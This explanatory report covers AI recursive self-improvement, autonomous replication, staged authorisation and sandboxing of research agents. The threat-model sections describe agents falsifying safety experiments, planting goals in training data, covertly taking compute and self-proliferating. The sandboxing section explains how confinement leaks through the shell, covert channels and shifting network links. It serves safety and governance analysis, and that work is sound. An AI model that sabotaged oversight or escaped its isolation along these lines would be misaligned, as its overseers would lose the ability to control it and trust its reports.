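# Staged authorisation and isolated environments for AI systems that modify themselves, replicate or do high-impact research

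## What self-modification, replication and high-impact research mean

An AI agent is a program that uses a language model to carry out a task in many steps, in which the model reads files, writes and runs code, looks at the result and chooses what to do next. AI companies use agents in their own research, and they can ask an agent to improve the code that runs it. Suppose a research agent is slow and an engineer asks it to find out why. The agent reads the program that passes it instructions and carries out its commands, and sees that the program discards useful results between steps. It rewrites that part, runs some test tasks and reports that it now finishes them in half the time.

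The agent's work raises a concern that an engineer's would not, because the program it edited may also contain the limits on what the agent can reach, the log of its actions and the test that decides whether a new version is better. An agent that can edit all of these can weaken the checks on its own work, even by mistake. The company may also let the faster agent make the next round of changes, and do the same with each later version. Researchers call this kind of loop recursive self-improvement. Many of them want such work kept inside computing environments with firm outer limits and authorised by people one step at a time. They want the same for AI systems that could copy themselves or carry out dangerous research.

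The phrase "recursive self-improvement" has no settled meaning. In 2007 Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, used it to describe a "seed AI", a system that people would design to understand and modify itself. *Definitions of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) collects his wording and other early examples. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Recursive Self Improvement Initiative* defines it as a system improving its own architecture, training process or code enough to become meaningfully more capable, with the improved version then making further improvements. The Los Angeles Times' *Will AI models achieve the ability to improve autonomously?* reports that some companies count any contribution from AI to improving models, while others count only AI that pursues improvement with full autonomy. People can therefore disagree about whether recursive self-improvement has begun at the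 same laboratory.

### What an agent can change

Self-modification is a change an AI system makes to its own instructions, tools, code or weights, or to the training of its successor. These changes vary widely in how easily a person can see and undo them.

Text is the easiest part of itself for an AI system to change. A model starts each task with written instructions, called a prompt. Many agents also keep a memory, which consists of notes they write in one session and read in the next. An agent that writes "run the short tests first" in its notes will behave differently in its next session, even though the underlying model hasn't changed. Anyone with access can read the note and delete it.

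Changes to tools and code go further, as in the example of the slow research agent. The program around a model, called its harness, determines which tools the model can use and which of its commands take effect. A person can still read the new code and restore the old version, but a small edit can have effects that few readers would spot, and it may let the agent do things it could not do before.

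Weights are the numbers, learned in training, that turn a model's input into its output. An agent changes them when it produces training data, chooses the settings and starts a training run. People can't read such a change as they would a line of code, so they have to test the new model and infer what is different. Live Science's *Could AI ever build itself?* describes an experiment in which a system called A-Evolve-Training had to improve a language model with 30 billion parameters. Over four rounds it tried different training techniques, used the results to adjust its next experiments, and modestly raised the model's benchmark scores. Peter Bentley, a professor of digital biology at University College London, was unimpressed because computer systems have refined themselves from feedback for decades. He said it is much harder for a system to do the research behind a more powerful successor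 without relying on human expertise and existing hardware.

Training that successor is the largest change, and the word "self" fits it least well because the successor is a different model. The older model may have contributed anything from a few lines of code to most of the plan. Salvaggio (2026), in *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement*, asks what the "self" is. For now, a fair answer would be a company, whose staff, computers and models together produce the next model, with the models doing a growing share of the work.

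Much of this is already common. Chen, Wang and Qu (2026), in *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI*, list systems that revise their own outputs, adapt their harnesses during deployment and train on data they generate. The computer scientist John Thickstun told the Associated Press that older models have for years helped to write the code behind newer ones. CSET's *When AI Builds AI* reports that some observers see this as the start of a feedback loop, while others see ordinary tool use in work that people direct. A system that keeps the whole loop going by itself would be new. Wen (2026), in another survey with the same main title as Chen, Wang and Qu's, concludes that systems can retain useful changes and, in limited settings, get better at producing the next ones. Studies have not yet established self-improvement that is unrestricted or that reliably accelerates.

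### Who sets the direction

*Recursive Self-Improvement and Automated AI Research and Development* (Sarma, Steratore and colleagues, October 2026) reviews the evidence for the research organisation RAND. It proposes a taxonomy of activity relevant to recursive self-improvement, a wider category than the loop itself. Sarma and colleagues found that AI systems already automate significant parts of AI research, and several leading laboratories report that AI generates a majority of their new code. No disclosed system sets its own research agenda or designs its own successors. However, public evidence is limited, as they found no systematic reporting on how much of the research AI does, how much computing power goes to experiments that AI directs, or how much of the improvement in models comes from AI's ideas.

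Other classifications also depend on who makes the decisions. Researchers in China have proposed a five-level scale in a preprint that Live Science summarises. People lead development at the lower levels. At higher levels, systems identify their own weaknesses and choose how to address them, and eventually they also improve their methods of self-improvement. In the Hyperdimensional essay *Iron Makes Iron* (2026), an OpenAI employee writing in a personal capacity uses only two categories. In weak recursion, a technology is a key input to making more and better versions of itself, as iron was for Iron Age smiths. In strong recursion, the technology autonomously plans and carries out the development of its successor, which the employee believes has never happened.

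Evidence from November 2026 bears more on the first half of RAND's finding than on the second. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, spent eleven weeks examining how Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models, uses AI in its own research. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) estimates that this research was moving at about twice the pace of a year earlier. But according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* (2026), human researchers remained in control, much of the gain came from their use of AI as an assistant, and METR saw only "some signs" that fully autonomous contributions would soon play a larger role. Sam McCandlish, one of Anthropic's founders, also wrote in a post reprinted in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) that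 AI cannot yet make the most important contributions to model training on its own.

Outsiders can check little of this, since Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. A few days later, according to *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026), Anthropic told investors that it had met its own policy's threshold for accelerated progress, but it based this on what it expects from future models. RAND's finding still holds for what is public. METR's closer look covered one company, and outsiders still depend largely on what other laboratories choose to report about the systems they run internally.

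### Copies, with and without permission

A company with a popular chatbot runs many instances of the same model at once and starts more when demand rises. Laboratories do the same with research agents. In February 2026, Hyperdimensional's *On Recursive Self-Improvement (Part I)* forecast that the effective workforce of each leading American laboratory would grow within a year or two from thousands to tens of thousands, then hundreds of thousands, nearly all of them AI. This is ordinary scaling because people decide to start the instances, know where they run and can switch them off.

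Autonomous replication means an AI system making working copies of itself, and keeping them running, without a person's approval. Copying the model's files is not enough, because a copy needs suitable hardware and continued access to it. *Bare Minimum Mitigations for Autonomous AI Development* (Clymer, Duan et al., 2025) describes two hypothetical routes. In an unauthorised internal deployment, agents take computing power that the developer meant for experiments and use it for their own purposes, which might include running more copies. In self-proliferation, agents move their software onto the internet, acquire resources there and continue to improve, perhaps for months or years before they become extremely dangerous.

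An agent that starts even one copy of itself without a person's approval and keeps it running is replicating, whereas a company that deliberately starts a hundred thousand instances is scaling. The distinction is harder to apply when an engineer allows an agent to start up to twenty helpers for a job. Those helpers have a person's approval even though nobody approved each one, but a twenty-first would not. Someone has to write down the limit and count the helpers to know when the agent has exceeded it.

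### Why AI development counts as high-impact research

High-impact research is research whose results or experiments could cause large-scale harm, above all in biology, cyber-attack and AI development itself. A study of how a virus spreads can help someone make a vaccine or a weapon, and a program that finds software flaws can help someone fix them or exploit them. The benefits are as real as the dangers, so the label should be treated as a reason for care without implying a ban.

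It takes more argument to show that AI development is high-impact research, because its experiments don't release pathogens. One reason to include it is that a more capable general model may also be better at biology and at breaking into computers. Clymer and colleagues describe an extreme case in which AI agents, with little human help, improve within about a year to the point where they could disrupt key government institutions or cause tens of millions of deaths. They call the paths to this outcome speculative and say it may never happen. But rapid improvement would worsen what they call adaptation lag, the delay between the arrival of a capability and the arrival of safeguards and institutions that can deal with it.

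The experiments also carry risks before any result leaves the company. Sarma and colleagues point out that research agents have insider-level access to a laboratory's most sensitive code, data and models, and that an attacker who compromised one could subtly influence future AI systems. Clymer and colleagues consider the risk that the agent itself might falsify the results of safety experiments or embed dangerous goals in the training data it writes for other models. All this can happen during internal deployment, the use of a model inside the company that built it, whether or not the model is publicly released. Testing a model just before public release is therefore too late to prevent these harms.

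In July 2026 more than 1,300 employees of leading AI companies called in a letter for the US government to build the capacity to "pace" automated AI research through international coordination. The letter claims that automating this research would pose serious risks, according to *How Should the US Prepare for Increasingly Automated AI R&D?* (Fist, Khan and colleagues, 2026). One argument against heavy restriction is that the same work produces safeguards. OpenAI, quoted in the Los Angeles Times, says an automated AI researcher "can also be an automated safety or alignment researcher" (alignment is the effort to make a model's aims match what people intend). *Iron Makes Iron* supports outside evaluators and audits but opposes a ban on using AI to build better AI. Few on either side treat the work as harmless, but they disagree about how tightly to control it.

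### The 2024 rule on human approval

The best-known rule for such work comes from a meeting in Beijing on 10 and 11 March 2024, part of the International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS) between Chinese and Western scientists. The signatories included the Turing Award winners Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, as well as Stuart Russell and Andrew Yao, according to Silicon UK's *AI Researchers In West, China Identify AI ‘Red Lines’*. IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on Red Lines in Artificial Intelligence* (2024) lists five lines that AI systems should not cross. Under the one on autonomous replication or improvement, no AI should "be able to copy or improve itself without explicit human approval and assistance". This rule also covers the creation of new AI systems of similar or greater abilities.

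The rule's wording is stricter than its usual paraphrase. "Be able to" refers to what a system can do. A system instructed not to copy itself would still have that ability, and only a barrier outside the system would remove it. "Assistance" requires a person to take part as well as consent. Read literally, the rule would even apply to an agent that writes itself a useful note.

The signatories did not define "approval", leaving open who may give it, how much that person must understand, and whether one approval can cover many small changes. They placed the burden of proof on developers, who should show that their systems will not cross the lines, for example through rigorous tests or mathematical proofs. IDAIS's later *Consensus Statement on AI Safety as a Global Public Good* calls for developers to demonstrate this to domestic authorities. In April 2025, after a workshop with 20 participants,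 Clymer and colleagues still found the criteria for meaningful approval unclear, though their recommendations offer part of an answer. They recommend that developers understand the safety-critical details of how people or agents train and test a system, a standard that a manager would fail by approving a change that nobody on the staff can explain. They also recommend that developers not rely on AI to assess safety evidence without a compelling reason to trust it.

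### How isolation, review and permission fit together

In staged authorisation, people grant permission one step at a time. Each step requires new evidence and allows a defined increase in scale, access or autonomy. A gate is the decision point between two stages, where the work proceeds, changes or stops. A developer can set some gates in advance using capability thresholds, which are stated levels of ability at which stronger safeguards are required.

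To gather the evidence, people have to let the agent act somewhere it can't do much damage. An isolated environment is a computing environment that limits what a system inside it can reach, with those limits enforced from outside the system. In the opening example, that outside enforcement could fail. If the rule against network access is part of the harness, and the agent is allowed to edit the harness, the agent can remove the rule.

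The evidence then needs independent review, which means assessment by people who do not answer to the team seeking permission or to the system being assessed. The team has a stake in the outcome because it wants the faster agent. The agent can write a fluent account of its own test results, but a reviewer who relies on that account alone has not verified them.

The slow research agent might first receive a copy of its harness in an isolated environment with no route to the company's live systems, and make its change there. Engineers would then collect the edited code, the test results and a log that the agent cannot alter. Reviewers from outside the team would read the edit, rerun the tests and look for side effects, such as a new permission or a gap in the log. They might write up their conclusion as a safety case, which is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a stated activity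 is acceptably safe under stated conditions. At the gate, the company could refuse the new version, send it back, or let it do a small share of real work with the access specified in the decision. If the team later wanted the agent to start training runs, the team would have to return to the gate with evidence about training runs.

An agent's work becomes useful when a result, a piece of code or a new model leaves the isolated environment, so isolation without the later steps would only postpone the question of whether to release that work. Without isolation, reviewers may find a fault only after it has caused harm.

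A fixed waiting period allows time for safety tests but, unlike a gate, ends whatever the tests find. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) includes speed limits on recursive self-improvement among its principles for legislation. Amodei, who heads Anthropic, suggested a period of 60 to 90 days in which companies could not use a frontier model to improve the abilities of future ones, and said that Anthropic would try a 14-day version, according to Οικονομικός Ταχυδρόμος's *Anthropic* (2026), a Greek news report. The part of his proposal that lets regulators extend the wait would come closest to a gate, provided that they base their decision on the evidence.

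## How AI capability could grow faster than people can check it

In 1965 the mathematician I. J. Good, who had worked alongside Alan Turing, described an "ultraintelligent machine" that could far surpass all the intellectual activities of any person. Designing machines is one of those activities, he reasoned, so this machine could design a better one. Good thought an "intelligence explosion" would "unquestionably" follow, and that it would leave human intelligence far behind. People who worry about recursive self-improvement still reason along these lines, but the full argument needs more steps than Good gave it:

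- AI systems can do all or most of the work of AI research as well as people can.
- The results of that work make AI systems better at AI research.
- Each improvement adds more research ability than it takes to find the next one.
- Nothing else that the research needs, such as chips, experiments or data, runs short.
- The people who test and supervise the systems cannot speed up to match.

Good inferred the explosion from his definition of the machine as able to do the research. He did not ask whether improvements would become harder to find, or whether something other than a lack of ideas would slow the machine down. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) show in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* that either problem could prevent the explosion. The claim that AI could improve faster than people can test and supervise it was added later, and it makes Good's forecast a safety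 concern.

### Returns to research

Whether improvements come faster or slower depends largely on the returns to research. Writers on AI growth, including Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson, measure these returns with r, the number of times software performance doubles when cumulative research effort (all the research done so far) doubles. Software performance means how much AI work a fixed stock of chips can do. Doubling cumulative effort multiplies software performance by four if r is 2, but only by about 1.6 if r is 0.7.

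The definition implies that performance doubles each time cumulative research effort grows by a factor of 2^(1/r), so each doubling takes 2^(1/r) times as much research as the one before. This factor is above one for any positive r, which means ideas always get harder to find. Growth speeds up only if research capacity increases by more than this factor with each doubling.

Now suppose that AI does all the research on a fixed stock of chips. Each time the software doubles in performance, the same chips do twice as much research per month. The next doubling needs 2^(1/r) times as much work, and the laboratory gets through that work twice as fast, so the time it takes changes by a factor of

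2^(1/r) ÷ 2 = 2^(1/r − 1).

Performance also rises during each doubling, but it does so in the same proportion every time and the ratio still holds. If the first doubling takes six months, the next three look like this:

| r | Factor | First doubling | Second | Third | Fourth |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.71 | 6 months | 4.2 months | 3 months | 2.1 months |
| 1 | 1 | 6 months | 6 months | 6 months | 6 months |
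| 0.7 | 1.35 | 6 months | 8.1 months | 10.9 months | 14.6 months |

Suppose a safety team needs three months to review each new version, and the laboratory keeps working in the meantime. At r = 0.7, the share of a doubling that fits into one review falls from half for the first doubling to little more than a quarter for the third. At r = 1, the laboratory is always halfway through the next doubling when a review ends. At r = 2, the third doubling takes three months, the same as a review. By the time the reviewers report on the version produced by that doubling, the laboratory has completed the fourth and is more than halfway through the fifth. Making the laboratory wait for each review would stop it from getting ahead of the reviewers but would delay its work.

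The starting speed matters as well as r. If r = 1 and the first doubling takes two months, every later doubling would also take two months, and the reviewers would still always be late.

At r = 2 the doubling times shrink so quickly that infinitely many of them fit into about 20 months, which no real system could achieve. Cunningham and colleagues use the term "intelligence explosion" only for this mathematical case, in which capability becomes infinite in finite time. They study a weaker claim, which they call self-sustaining acceleration, that AI progress keeps speeding up even if the number of researchers, the stock of chips and other outside inputs stay the same.

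### What the simple model leaves out

The model includes only the thinking involved in AI research and leaves out the experiments, which occupy chips for hours or weeks. According to one estimate cited by Cunningham and colleagues, experiments used 90% of OpenAI's research computing in 2024, and the final training runs of its models used the other 10%. If a laboratory had a thousand times as many AI researchers but no more chips, most of them would be waiting for chips. Choosing better experiments could make up for some of the shortage, but nobody knows how much, because the one attempt to estimate it that Cunningham and colleagues report was inconclusive.

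Partial automation also limits the speed-up. If people still do a fifth of the work, and nobody can shorten or bypass that part, research can never go more than five times as fast, however quick the AI becomes. A similar limit can apply within the software itself. Cunningham and colleagues consider a model whose training involves two processes, of which AI can improve only one. Progress is fast at first, then stalls because the other process accounts for nearly all the remaining training cost, a pattern they call a growth spurt. Limited room for improvement has a similar effect. For example, code that already uses a chip at 50% of its capacity can get at most twice as fast.

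A shortage of chips could also hold back training. Some improvements to algorithms help mainly in very large training runs. Cunningham and colleagues cite research estimating yearly algorithmic progress at 1.5 times for small runs and 2.5 times for the largest. An AI system that discovered such improvements would still need more chips to benefit from them.

Looking at software alone also leaves out economic feedback loops that could speed up growth. A company with better AI models earns more and attracts more investment, which it can spend on chips and data. Cunningham and colleagues add these loops to their model and find that the loops could sustain an acceleration that software alone could not, though they expect them to work more slowly.

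### Whether the loop sustains itself yet

Cunningham and colleagues test the argument against data by multiplying three quantities: the return to research, which is closely related to r; the extra research effort that comes from a more capable model; and the extra capability that comes from more efficient algorithms. Acceleration sustains itself when the product is above one. In the fully automated model, doubling software performance doubles research effort, so the last two quantities multiply to exactly one, and whether acceleration sustains itself depends on whether r is above one.

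The analysis uses the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), a capability score that the research group Epoch AI computes from many benchmarks. Algorithms have recently become about three times as efficient each year while research inputs have also roughly tripled, which gives a return to research of about 1. Making algorithms 2.7 times as efficient adds about 6.5 ECI points. With these values, the feedback loop between AI capability and AI research sustains itself if one extra ECI point raises research productivity by at least 15%.

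The best available evidence suggests that the real gain is 9% a point or less. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points above Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February 2025, when studies had found no clear benefit from AI on engineering tasks. Anthropic's engineers have since reported a fourfold gain from using Claude, which works out to about 9% for each of the 16 points. Cunningham and colleagues think the engineers' figure is too high. They conclude that the loop does not yet sustain itself but is getting stronger. The 9% is an average over more than a year, so the latest points may well add more than the early ones.

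The conclusion depends heavily on the return to research. At 9% a point, the other two quantities multiply to about 0.6, so a return above 1.7 would be enough for self-sustaining acceleration. One estimate in the same paper has algorithms improving tenfold a year, which would imply a return of about 2.1 if research inputs still only tripled. But inputs may also be growing faster than the calibration assumes. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research computing used to run its coding models had grown a hundredfold in six months. The calibration is therefore a reason to doubt that self-sustaining acceleration has begun, but doesn't rule it out.

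### Evidence from inside Anthropic

Anthropic reported in a September 2026 post on measuring the pace of AI development that Claude led 26% of the company's AI research and development work in August, up from under 1% in February. People still supervised that work. The figures come from Anthropic's R&D Automation Index, for which the company used its own models to rate the work. If those models tend to overrate AI's contribution, the figures are too high.

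Claude's share of the work also doesn't measure how much it speeds up research. If Claude had done its 26% instantly and everything else had taken as long as before, research would have gone only about 1.35 times as fast. An assistant that helped people with the other 74% could speed research up far more without changing the index. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, by the blogger thezvi, quotes an extrapolation by Benjamin Todd in which Claude leads Anthropic's research by mid-2027 and does nearly all of it by the end of that year. Six months of growth from almost nothing is weak evidence of where the share will level off.

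METR's main calculation of the pace of progress used Anthropic's own version of the ECI. The Indian Express reports that scores had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) notes that other ways of analysing the benchmarks gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9, and that the figure fell to 1.4 when METR included models from other developers. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR said this figure might be lower because Anthropic's earlier scores understated its models, or because the company tunes its models to benchmarks less than its competitors do.

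METR was confident that faster growth in training compute had not caused the acceleration. It guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the current speed-up, and thought that other causes had played a large part in late 2025. The 80% estimate matters most to the feedback argument but has the least support. The published evidence includes no controlled comparison of teams working with and without the newest models. In informal polls, employees who used Anthropic's most capable internal model estimated that it made them about 12 times as productive. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) explains that METR considered this very weak evidence because respondents had put little effort into their answers and because speeding up individual employees does not speed up the whole company by the same amount. In a May review of an earlier Anthropic risk report, METR (2026) had already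 objected to the company's use of a staff survey, citing its small sample and the framing of its questions.

Anthropic invited METR to carry out the assessment shortly before a planned stock-market listing. METR accepts no payment for such work, according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*, although Salvaggio's description of the assessment as commissioned by Anthropic could suggest otherwise. METR did receive free use of Anthropic's models. According to Bot Mutiny, one member of METR's team had declined a job offer from Anthropic, and a colleague without that conflict reviewed the person's work. Anthropic dropped a planned check of how it divided its computing power between capability and safety work.

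The redactions are a bigger problem than the invitation. The material Anthropic removed from METR's report of about 100 pages includes estimates of algorithmic progress and details of possible bottlenecks, which an outsider would need to estimate r. Sam McCandlish, the Anthropic founder, accepted that the redactions make METR's work harder to check. In the post that ETV Bharat reprinted, he defended them, saying the details were commercially sensitive and could show other developers how to go faster. He has a point, since publishing ways to speed up progress would worsen the problem METR was studying. But the public still has to take METR's word on why the pace doubled.

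In August, Anthropic's public risk report said that AI was speeding up the company's research "but not yet by a factor of 2". According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), the private version said it was plausible that the overall gain exceeded a factor of two, and METR calculated a figure of 1.97 from one of the indicators in that version. METR concluded that the public report understated the acceleration.

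Even if a doubling of the pace were certain, it would not show that the loop sustains itself, because research could speed up once and then continue at the new rate. The argument for an explosion requires repeated speed-ups, each helping to cause the next. METR saw no significant bottleneck that would stop further progress in the next 12 months. But it said it was not confident in this view, and that its understanding of the bottlenecks had changed several times during the assessment.

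### The dispute over an intelligence explosion

In *Where's the 'intelligence explosion'?* (September 2026), the technology writer Ramez Naam looked for signs of an explosion in the published trends. He read OpenAI's results on real research tasks as flat, which is hard to reconcile with AI systems that rapidly get better at research. The usual reply is that he could see only part of the data. Peter Wildeford, whom thezvi quotes, argues that the acceleration appears only when the data include unreleased models. METR's figures give Wildeford some support, because Anthropic's published estimate of 1.7 rose to 1.9 when METR added newer internal models.

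That reply is more convincing for Anthropic than for the industry, because no other company has published a comparable outside assessment of its internal models. Thezvi, who expects very fast progress, concedes that someone who looked only at public models could reasonably see one jump and otherwise an unchanged trend. Naam's reading therefore remains a fair account of the public record, though that record is poor evidence of whether progress has begun to accelerate inside laboratories.

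Salvaggio objects to the concept itself. He argues that recent models owe much of their progress to training that rewards answers a program can check, and that benchmarks test the same kind of answer. Such training can make a model much better at code and mathematics without giving it the other abilities it would need to improve itself. He also compares a closed loop to a microphone in front of its own loudspeaker, because many copies of one model, trained on the same material, would converge on the same ideas and amplify their own errors.

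He supports this with an experiment that Kirgis and colleagues published in July 2026. They gave AI agents research questions from scientists' unpublished papers and asked those scientists to judge the results. The agents handled the engineering, but they kept pursuing approaches that had clearly failed and did not use feedback to start again. The scientists rejected their work. The study covered only two papers, so it is better evidence of how agents fail than of how often they do.

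A feedback loop doesn't need a model that is good at everything, which answers part of the objection. Cunningham and colleagues distinguish narrow abilities, which help to find better algorithms, from the broad ones that most of the economy needs. A program can check the results of writing faster code or tuning a training run, so narrow abilities could accelerate while broad ones lagged behind. Such a system could still be dangerous, because success at breaking into a computer is also easy to check.

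Salvaggio's point about choosing what to investigate is harder to answer. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* compares the decisions of human researchers with those of the company's models. According to Cunningham and colleagues, Claude Mythos Preview beat the researchers 64% of the time in April 2026, up from 50% for models released in 2025. However, Anthropic ran this comparison on its own model, and making a good choice within a project is easier than recognising that the whole project should stop. For now people supply that judgement, along with new data and ideas that keep the loop from relying only on its own output. Salvaggio's criticism is therefore a reason to doubt full automation in the near future, but not to doubt METR's finding, because METR attributed most of the speed-up to AI that assists people.

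### What researchers have measured

The best-supported claim is that AI helps to improve AI. Surveys, code output and METR's assessment all support it, although the size of the effect is uncertain. Full automation remains a forecast. Cunningham and colleagues cite a METR study from August 2025 in which experts gave a median 20% chance, and experienced forecasters 8%, that growth in effective compute (training compute multiplied by the efficiency of the algorithms) would triple by 2029. In May 2026 Jack Clark of Anthropic gave a 60% chance that an AI system would be able to build its own successor by the end of 2028. According to the magazine Exame, a September 2026 paper by 22 researchers included what they called tentative extrapolations, some of which suggest that AI could automate months-long research projects by mid-2028.

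Estimates of r are part measurement and part conjecture. They are based on a period when people did the research, and may not hold when AI does it. Cunningham and colleagues list what companies could publish to improve them: how fast their algorithms are improving, how they divide research spending between staff, experiments and running models, and what share of technical advances comes from AI. They found no public data on how much laboratories spend on running AI models for their own research. No fully automated loop exists to observe, so claims on both sides about whether chips, experiments or data would stop one are conjecture.

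### What could go wrong when checking falls behind

Clymer and colleagues separate the dangers of handing research over to AI agents from the dangers of rapid improvement. The dangers of delegation don't depend on r, so a laboratory could face them even if progress were slowing down.

An AI agent could sabotage safety work by falsifying experiments, planting goals in training data or interfering with safeguards. For example, some developers use one AI model to judge whether another behaves well, and a judge with hidden aims could fail to report bad behaviour. An agent could also use a company's computing power without authorisation, perhaps for research into evading the systems that monitor it. It might also tamper with servers so that staff no longer know what is running on them. Clymer and colleagues compare this with Stuxnet, the malicious software that hid its activity from scientists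 in Iran. A dishonest employee could also direct agents to do any of this.

These scenarios assume an agent with harmful aims or a person who misuses it, and Clymer and colleagues offer them as possibilities to prepare for. Their account of rapid improvement is more speculative. Agents might refine their own algorithms, or a model might generate training data, learn from it and become better at generating more. If either process led to rapid improvement, leaks would become more serious. Someone who steals a model normally has to hire researchers to keep it up to date, but a model that could improve itself would keep getting more dangerous after a theft, or after it had copied itself out of the company. Clymer and colleagues acknowledge that wider access to powerful AI could also strengthen defences and prevent a few companies from holding too much power, and they are unsure whether these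 benefits would outweigh the dangers.

Adaptation lag is the danger that the growth model describes most directly. Developers may not have time to design and test new protections before the next AI model arrives. The lag also affects governments. When Clymer and colleagues wrote in April 2025, the British and American AI institutes assessed models only before public release and had no way to track the ones that companies used internally.

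METR's work at Anthropic shows that outside assessment can lag behind development even without an explosion in capability. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from its models as of 15 July was low, although it thought those models might already have crossed the company's early-warning threshold. METR published the review 16 weeks later, on 5 November. By then, the Indian Express reports, Anthropic had finished training two newer models, one in August and September and the other in September and October. A judgement about the July models could not cover either of them, so any limit on what the newer models could reach had to work before outsiders had finished assessing the older ones.

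## How isolated environments are built and tested

People who build isolated environments work from the rule that a system must not enforce its own limits. The controls on which files an agent can open, which machines it can contact and when it must stop should run outside the agent's environment, under accounts that the agent can't use.

The rule is good practice for any program, but it is essential for one that modifies itself, because each change can invalidate earlier safety tests. Suppose engineers test an agent's harness on Monday and find that it blocks every attempt to open a network connection. On Tuesday the agent rewrites the harness to make it faster. Monday's result no longer applies, so the engineers have to repeat the test. They have to repeat it after every later edit too, including edits to notes and scripts that nobody considered part of the safety equipment. If the block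 is instead in network equipment outside the agent's machine, Tuesday's edit does not affect it and Monday's result still applies.

### Confinement before AI agents

The problem is older than AI agents. In *A Note on the Confinement Problem* (1973), the computer scientist Butler Lampson imagined a customer who gives private data to a service program and wants to be sure that the program's owner can't get the data from it. Blocking files and messages would not be enough, because the program could hide information in the bill it produces or signal to another program by varying how heavily it uses the machine. Takashita (2026) summarises the difficulty in *Reachability, Not Observation*: a confined program can leak through channels that the person confining it did not list.

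In the 2010s, several writers applied this to AI systems that might look for such channels on purpose. Roman Yampolskiy proposed physical isolation in 2012. Stuart Armstrong and colleagues that same year, and James Babcock and colleagues in 2017, reached what Takashita calls the literature's working conclusion, that a capable AI in a box will find its way out. They had to argue from hypothetical systems because no AI at the time could seriously try to escape. By 2026, AI companies had models that could, and had begun using them to test the barriers.

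### The layers, from the inside out

OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (18 November 2026) describes three barriers around OpenAI's most capable models during research. Sandboxes restrict a model's privileges, virtual machines separate its work from the underlying computer, and network and cloud perimeters cut the whole cluster of computers off from the internet. Keeping these barriers intact, and responding if they fail, also depends on credentials, logs and a way to stop the model from outside.

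The barriers have to be in place during training, well before release. OpenAI trains agents partly by reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts many tasks and training strengthens whatever earned a reward. The model therefore runs code and uses tools from the start. OpenAI's *Securing our frontier model training environment* notes that a model at this stage may not have finished its safety training. The UK AI Security Institute's *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026) similarly notes that, across the industry, risks now emerge during development, and progress has outpaced several of the practices for managing them.

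Several barriers protect better than one only if they fail for different reasons. If each of three barriers had a one-in-a-hundred chance of failing, and the failures were unrelated, the chance of all three failing would be one in a million. If one stolen password could open all three, that chance would be close to one in a hundred.

**Restricted privileges.** The innermost layer limits which files, commands and tools an agent's process can use. It depends on the operating system to enforce those limits and on a complete list of permissions. Takashita listed ten effects a coding agent could achieve with its tools, then removed every tool named for each effect. Five remained possible because the agent still had a shell, a program that runs typed commands. Banning named tools is therefore a weak limit, and engineers do better to check which effects remain possible by any path. In another test,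 Takashita planted eight holes in a trading application. A check of every possible path through the code found all eight, while the application's previous list of forbidden text strings found two, because such a list can catch only what its author thought of. Takashita chose the holes himself, so the ratio shouldn't be expected to hold elsewhere.

A **virtual machine** is a software imitation of a computer, with its own operating system, that runs on a real one. An agent that gains full control of that operating system still controls only the imitation. This layer depends on the hypervisor, the program that runs the virtual machines and keeps them apart, and on the hardware beneath it. Richard Ho, OpenAI's head of hardware, complained in September 2025 that much safety work is done in software and assumes secure hardware that someone can switch off. He wanted stop controls built into the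 hardware, according to TechRadar's *'The models are really devious'*.

**Network and cloud perimeters** limit what an agent can contact if it gets past the inner layers. They depend on correct settings across a large and changing installation, and every service the agent is allowed to contact is also a possible way through. Inspecting traffic at a single moment can miss a way through. Takashita gives the example of four computers, two on each side of a boundary, whose links change at every step. At even-numbered steps the links join only computers on the same side, and at odd-numbered steps they cross. An engineer who inspects the network at an even step sees nothing to block, yet a message can get across in two steps. It is safer to work out from the configuration every connection that could ever open.

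OpenAI has gone further for its frontier models and removed live internet access from training. To let the models learn to search and browse, it built what it calls an offline world from saved web pages. Engadget's *OpenAI says it's cutting off internet access for frontier model training* reports that agents keep their browsers and coding tools in this environment, and can communicate only with agents that OpenAI has authorised. The company considers the live internet unnecessary for training and for "most evaluation", which implies that some tests still need it. It plans to keep the restriction until better safeguards justify wider access, but has not said what those safeguards would have to achieve.

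A stricter design, the air gap, has no physical connection to outside networks. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI researcher, told Fortune that it would mean stationing research teams at data centres around the world, and he doubted that the extra security would justify the cost (*OpenAI Cuts Off Frontier AI Models From Live Internet*). People would also still carry files in and out, and somebody would have to inspect those files. Cutting the network also does not affect what an agent passes to itself. Takashita counted six channels through which one agent could carry information past a reset of its working memory, and none of them used the network. Those channels also need limits if an agent can rewrite its own notes.

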